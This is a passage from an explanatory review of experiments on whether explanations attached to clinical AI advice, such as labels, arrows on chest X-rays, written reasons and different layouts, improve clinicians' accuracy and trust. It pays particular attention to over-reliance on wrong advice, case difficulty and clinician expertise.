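Physicians followed the labels in both experiments and believed that the drug worked better in the "highly sensitive" patients. With the useful drug, following the labels would have harmed the other group. Treating all 30 patients in that group would have led to about 21 recoveries, but treating 56% of them would have led to only about 14.

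Physicians who followed the label also saw less of the evidence against it. With the useful drug, a typical physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without it. The average rating of 69.5 is close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients, so many physicians may have reported that rate instead of the drug's effect. They left about 13 of the less sensitive patients untreated, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right. But a lack of comparisons can't be the whole explanation, because physicians saw plenty of untreated patients with the useless drug and still rated it far above zero.

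The experiments don't show that AI labels are more persuasive than labels from other sources, since no group saw any others. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier version that didn't present the classification as AI-based. They acknowledge that trusting a classification system may be sensible when the disease is unfamiliar and nothing else is known about the patient.

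The AI gave no reasons for its labels, so the experiments don't test explanations. Explaining why the AI called a patient "highly sensitive" would probably not have helped, because it wouldn't have tested whether the label was correct. A running table of recoveries with and without the drug, split by label, would have shown the error directly.

### The missing evidence from real patients

None of these studies measured effects on real patients. The doctors prescribed for mannequins, invented cases or patients whose treatment was already over, and the interviewees only discussed past cases. Sivaraman and colleagues describe their panel's ratings as an imperfect proxy for survival. Good results on past data also don't guarantee that a system will help patients. Festor and colleagues mention a kidney injury alert that performed well on such data but worsened patients' outcomes in use.

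*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) reports that researchers evaluate few AI decision support systems in practice. Measuring what an explanation adds to the advice would be even harder, because the difference in outcomes would probably be small. If 25% of patients died with the advice alone and 24% died with the explanation added, a trial would need roughly 29,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

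## How case difficulty and clinicians' experience change the effect

Most of the results so far are averages over all the cases and clinicians in an experiment, and an average can hide a useful effect. If an explanation raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on the hardest fifth of cases and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be only 2 points, which most of these experiments were too small to detect. A hospital might still want the explanation for those cases, or for the staff who find them hard.

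### What makes a case hard

A case can be complex in at least four ways. A patient in intensive care may have dozens of measurements, and reading them takes work even if they all point to the same diagnosis. The evidence may be ambiguous, as when a rash could be eczema or a skin lymphoma. There may be many possible answers. The physicians treating sepsis chose among 14 to 16 plans, whereas lay people judging a mole had two options. Time pressure can also make an ordinary case hard.

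An explanation that helps with one of these problems may not help with another. A SHAP chart shortens a long list of measurements but won't settle whether a rash is eczema. Comparing the rash with similar images might settle it, but that takes time.

Researchers often measure a case's difficulty by how clinicians did on it, such as how many got it wrong without AI help. By that measure, step-by-step replies from GPT-4 tended to do best on both the easier and the harder radiology cases. In the melanoma eye-tracking study, where difficulty meant disagreement among dermatologists, harder lesions drew only slightly more fixations. Neither measure shows why a case was hard, or whether it was also hard for the AI. For example, a faint fracture may be hard for a tired doctor to see but easy for the software to detect, while an unusual patient's case may be easy for the doctor but hard for the software.

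### Years, expertise and familiarity with AI

Experience can mean years in practice, expertise in the task or familiarity with AI. An emergency physician with 25 years in practice has less training in reading chest X-rays than a newly qualified radiologist, and neither may ever have used an AI tool.

Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 34 examined expertise, more than any other factor, but their definitions of an expert varied. Most used years of experience or level of training. A radiology resident might therefore count as an expert when compared with an emergency physician but as a non-expert when compared with a senior radiologist.

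### Two opposite predictions

Richer explanations might help most on hard cases, where the clinician doesn't already know the answer and an outline or a comparison image gives her something to check. But checking takes knowledge and time, which she lacks when a case is hard. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews in which some physicians and pharmacists working in cancer care skipped explanations that delayed them or seemed redundant, while others looked at explanations mainly to confirm their first judgement.

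Both arguments can be right. When the AI's advice is wrong, an explanation can prevent an error only if the clinician would otherwise accept the advice but knows enough to see the flaw. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Would accept wrong advice | Of these, would spot the flaw with an explanation | Errors prevented per 100 clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Moderate | 50% | 50% | 25 |
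| Hard | 90% | 10% | 9 |

Explanations help most with moderately difficult cases, so their benefit would appear to rise with difficulty in a study of easy and moderate cases, but to fall in a study of moderate and hard ones. Findings about experience could conflict in the same way, because a case that is easy for a specialist may be hard for a student.

Clinicians can benefit from correct advice without checking it. In any experiment where the AI is always right, an explanation that simply persuades people to follow the advice will raise accuracy most among those who would otherwise have been wrong, who are often the least experienced. We should therefore expect novices to appear to benefit most in such experiments.

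Some of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review fit the idea that checking an AI's advice takes knowledge. In two, experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. In another, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's confidence in its answer was low. But in one study, the experts who found explanations useful performed worse.

### Arrows on chest X-rays

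*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared 106 radiologists with 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays, with advice that listed the findings and a diagnosis. For half the patients, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the relevant area. A radiologist had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced colleague.

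Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.12). Only the first gain is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that arrows helped the non-radiologists more. Judging from the p-values, the difference between the gains, about 2 points, could plausibly range from 5 points in the radiologists' favour to 9 points in the non-radiologists'. The researchers' statistical model didn't test whether the effect of arrows depended on expertise.

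Radiologists also had less room to improve. When the advice was labelled as coming from an AI and included arrows, they were right about 95% of the time, compared with 87% for the other physicians. Arrows helped the radiologists much more on the hardest X-ray than on the other X-rays. This supports the prediction that explanations help most on hard cases, though it is only one case.

All of the advice was correct, and the researchers counted physicians' diagnoses as accurate if they agreed with it. The arrows therefore reduced under-reliance, but the experiment didn't test their effect when the advice was wrong. The evidence is also weaker for AI advice than the title suggests. Arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 when the advice was labelled as a colleague's. When it was labelled as an AI's, the multiplier from the same model was only about 1.3 (2.30 × 0.57), although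 the difference between the labels could be due to chance.

### Competence and confidence among medical students

A more recent experiment included wrong advice. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 medical students in China 15 exam-style questions, each asking which of five drugs to prescribe. Students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o and could then divide the points again. About half of the students, chosen at random, saw written reasons with the advice.

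GPT-4o was right 73% of the time. The reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 points when it was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, and both effects were statistically significant. With effects of this size, the reasons help overall if the AI is right more than about 44% of the time.

Khanna and colleagues then split the students by how accurate and how confident their initial answers were. The table shows accuracy without and with the written reasons.

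| Students | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate, more confident | 91.6% → 96.6% | 18.4% → 12.5% |
| More accurate, less confident | 87.9% → 91.5% | 22.4% → 10.0% |
| Less accurate, more confident | 81.8% → 96.7% | 8.6% → 4.9% |
| Less accurate, less confident | 85.3% → 90.1% | 10.6% → 7.6% |

The less accurate but confident students gained most from explanations of correct advice. Their gain of 14.9 points was about three times as large as any other group's and, judging by the published standard errors, is unlikely to be due to chance. These students had apparently been rejecting correct advice because they were sure of a wrong answer, and the explanations changed their minds.

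The paper also reports, less convincingly, that explanations of wrong advice most harmed students who were accurate but unsure. Their accuracy fell by 12.4 points, compared with 3.7 points for the confident, less accurate students, but the standard errors are large enough that chance could explain the gap. The less accurate students' scores also had little room to fall, since even without explanations they were right only about one time in ten when the advice was wrong. The physicians in the skin disease experiments looked resistant to error for the same reason, so Columbia DBMI's summary that the effect of persuasive explanations "fades sharply" with clinical training may be too strong.

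Khanna and colleagues suggest giving explanations to less competent clinicians and withholding them from more competent ones. But for the accurate but unsure students, the estimated net effect of explanations was a loss of 0.7 points, indistinguishable from zero. The split was exploratory, and all the participants were students, so the results may not apply to experienced doctors.

When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell in all four groups. If students had used the reasons to check the advice, we would expect accuracy to rise in at least one group, most likely among the more accurate students. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

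### Which radiologists benefit from AI advice?

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested whether experience predicts which radiologists benefit from an AI's advice. The AI gave only probabilities, so the study doesn't show who benefits from explanations.

In the study, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without the AI. Error was the distance from a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the AI, radiologists' average error ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI's effect varied between radiologists. Among those with survey data, average error fell by 0.5 points in the half who gained most and rose by 0.4 points in the other half.

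Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and experience with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain. Yu and colleagues also combined the three to sort radiologists into those expected to gain more and those expected to gain less, but the two groups gained almost the same amount (0.07 and 0.09 points). The confidence intervals are compatible with a true difference as large as about 0.45 points, so experience could still matter, but it probably explains no more than about half of the variation Yu and colleagues found.

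#### Why weaker readers can seem to gain more

Radiologists' performance without the AI didn't reliably predict their gain from using it either. A simpler analysis of the same data would have made it look predictive, because unusually good or bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean).

Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled, with a true average error of 10, and the AI has no effect on either. On the cases they read alone, one is unlucky and has an error of 12, while the other is lucky and has an error of 8. With the AI, both have an error of about 10. The first seems to have improved by about 2 points and the second to have got worse by about the same amount, so the AI seems to help weak readers and hurt strong ones.

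Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring each radiologist's unaided error on one set of cases and the gain on another, so that bad luck on the first set could not affect the measured gain. When they used all the cases for both, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about 0.36 points to the gain (p < 0.001). With separate sets, the relationship was no longer significant.

This problem affects studies that use the same unaided scores to identify weak readers and to measure their improvement. It shouldn't account for the differences Khanna and colleagues found between groups, because they compared students who saw explanations with similar students who didn't, and luck would affect both groups alike.

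The size of the AI's error predicted the effect of its assistance better than radiologists' experience did. Radiologists improved slightly when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, but their error rose by about 17 points when the AI was more than 80 points off. Such large mistakes were rare. Hospitals may benefit more from knowing which cases the AI gets wrong than from knowing which staff have the most experience.

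#### Experts and non-experts in other studies

Other studies differ on who gains more from AI advice. In Jackson and colleagues' review, nine studies found similar gains for experts and non-experts, six found larger gains for non-experts and two found larger gains for experts. Larger gains for non-experts don't necessarily bring them level with experts. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* pooled studies and found that junior doctors with AI still did worse than senior doctors with AI, after adjusting for the type of scan. In Yu and colleagues' study, the radiologists who did better alone also generally did better with the AI.

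### Four layouts and two levels of reliability

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how the layout of an explanation interacts with how reliable the AI is. They asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose 40 patients each, with help from a conversational AI. The patients had lung lesions that might be cancer, tuberculosis or inflammation. The doctors had up to 90 seconds to read the patient's history, symptoms, laboratory results and scan findings. They then saw the AI's diagnosis and reasons, and chose from three possible diagnoses.

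The reasons appeared as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Each participant used every layout with two versions of the AI, one of which gave wrong diagnoses more often.

The task was complex in that it had many inputs and overlapping evidence, but these doctors didn't find it hard. Based on the reported accuracies, they gave only about 31 wrong answers out of 880, about 20 with the less reliable AI and 11 with the more reliable one. Errors ranged from about 6 with the decision tree to 10 with the flowchart, out of 220 answers for each layout. Layout had no significant effect on accuracy, but a significant effect was unlikely with so few errors, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases.

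Layout did affect how long the doctors took.

| Average time per patient (seconds) | More reliable AI | Less reliable AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 79 | 107 | 28 |
| Table | 85 | 91 | 6 |
| Highlighted text | 87 | 96 | 9 |
| Flowchart | 99 | 113 | 14 |

The decision tree was the quickest layout with the more reliable AI and the second slowest with the less reliable one. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spent the extra time checking. Doctors may check a tree more readily because they can go back through each branch if they doubt the conclusion. But the times are averages over right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether doctors slowed down when the advice was wrong.

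Doctors were quickest overall with the table but trusted it least. They trusted highlighted text most and rated the decision tree as taking the least mental effort. Every layout gave reasons for the diagnosis, so the experiment can't show whether any of them was better than the diagnosis alone. All the participants had at least two years' clinical experience, and the researchers didn't compare more experienced doctors with less experienced ones.

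Rezaeian and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested AI advice on breast cancer online with 28 clinicians. The clinicians agreed less with the AI and took longer when it showed low confidence. High confidence increased trust but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. Some explanation features also raised stress, which could matter more on a busy ward than in an online experiment.

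### Why a count of studies can't rank the formats

Explanations helped in five of the 13 studies that Jackson and colleagues counted, had no effect in six and did harm in two. We can't tell from this count how large the effect is or which format works best, though it might suggest a slight advantage for explanations.

The review counted anything that researchers described as explaining, supporting or clarifying the AI's advice, so its 13 results cover many different things. One of the five improvements comes from a study that found local explanations better than global ones, which doesn't show that either is better than no explanation. *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) made the same kind of comparison in the experiment on marked regions and typical images.

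A study may also find no effect because it is too small to detect one. If explanations had the same benefit in all 13 studies, and each study had a 40% chance of detecting it, about five would report an improvement and eight would report no effect.

The count also combines results for right and wrong advice. Explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice in three studies, including two of the five that found an improvement. With a less accurate AI, the same explanations might have worsened performance in those two studies. To rank formats, researchers would need to test them on the same cases, with the same AI and similar clinicians. Only two studies in the review compared different local explanations, and neither found a difference in performance.

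### Trust depends on how researchers ask about it

Counts of trust studies have similar problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues found ten studies, published up to March 2023, that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Explanations raised trust in five studies, didn't change it in three, and could raise or lower it in the other two, depending on the explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one included only two physicians.

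One of the three "no effect" studies is the chest X-ray experiment with arrows. The arrows barely changed physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses but significantly raised their ratings of the advice, on a scale that included trust in its source. A reviewer who used that scale could count the study as showing increased trust, which would change the totals to six studies with an increase and two with no effect.

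Surveys about explanations also have mixed results. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of acute care staff agreed that understanding how an AI produces its output increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. But the 41 health professionals whom Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez surveyed in *Towards HCXAI* ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as influences on trust, though they still wanted explanations to support their own work.

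Whether clinicians have experienced an AI's accuracy or only been told about it may matter more than these rankings. The 275 health professionals in Ríos-Díaz's study, who only read descriptions of AI systems, gave far more weight to stated explainability than to stated accuracy. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, where doctors worked with the AI, reliability affected trust more than layout did. Trust fell from 4.7 to 2.7 out of 5 with the less reliable AI, while the most and least trusted layouts differed by only 1.2 points. The studies aren't directly comparable, because Ríos-Díaz's varied whether a system was explainable, while Chu's varied only how the system laid out its reasons. Still, a hospital that surveys staff before they use a system could overestimate how much explanations will matter to them once they do.

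Higher trust also doesn't always change clinicians' decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies of clinicians working with AI, with or without explanations. Clinicians reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use the AI in 28 of them, but only 11 documented a positive change in what clinicians did. The changes counted as positive included higher acceptance of the AI's recommendations and fewer second opinions, which help patients only when the AI is right.
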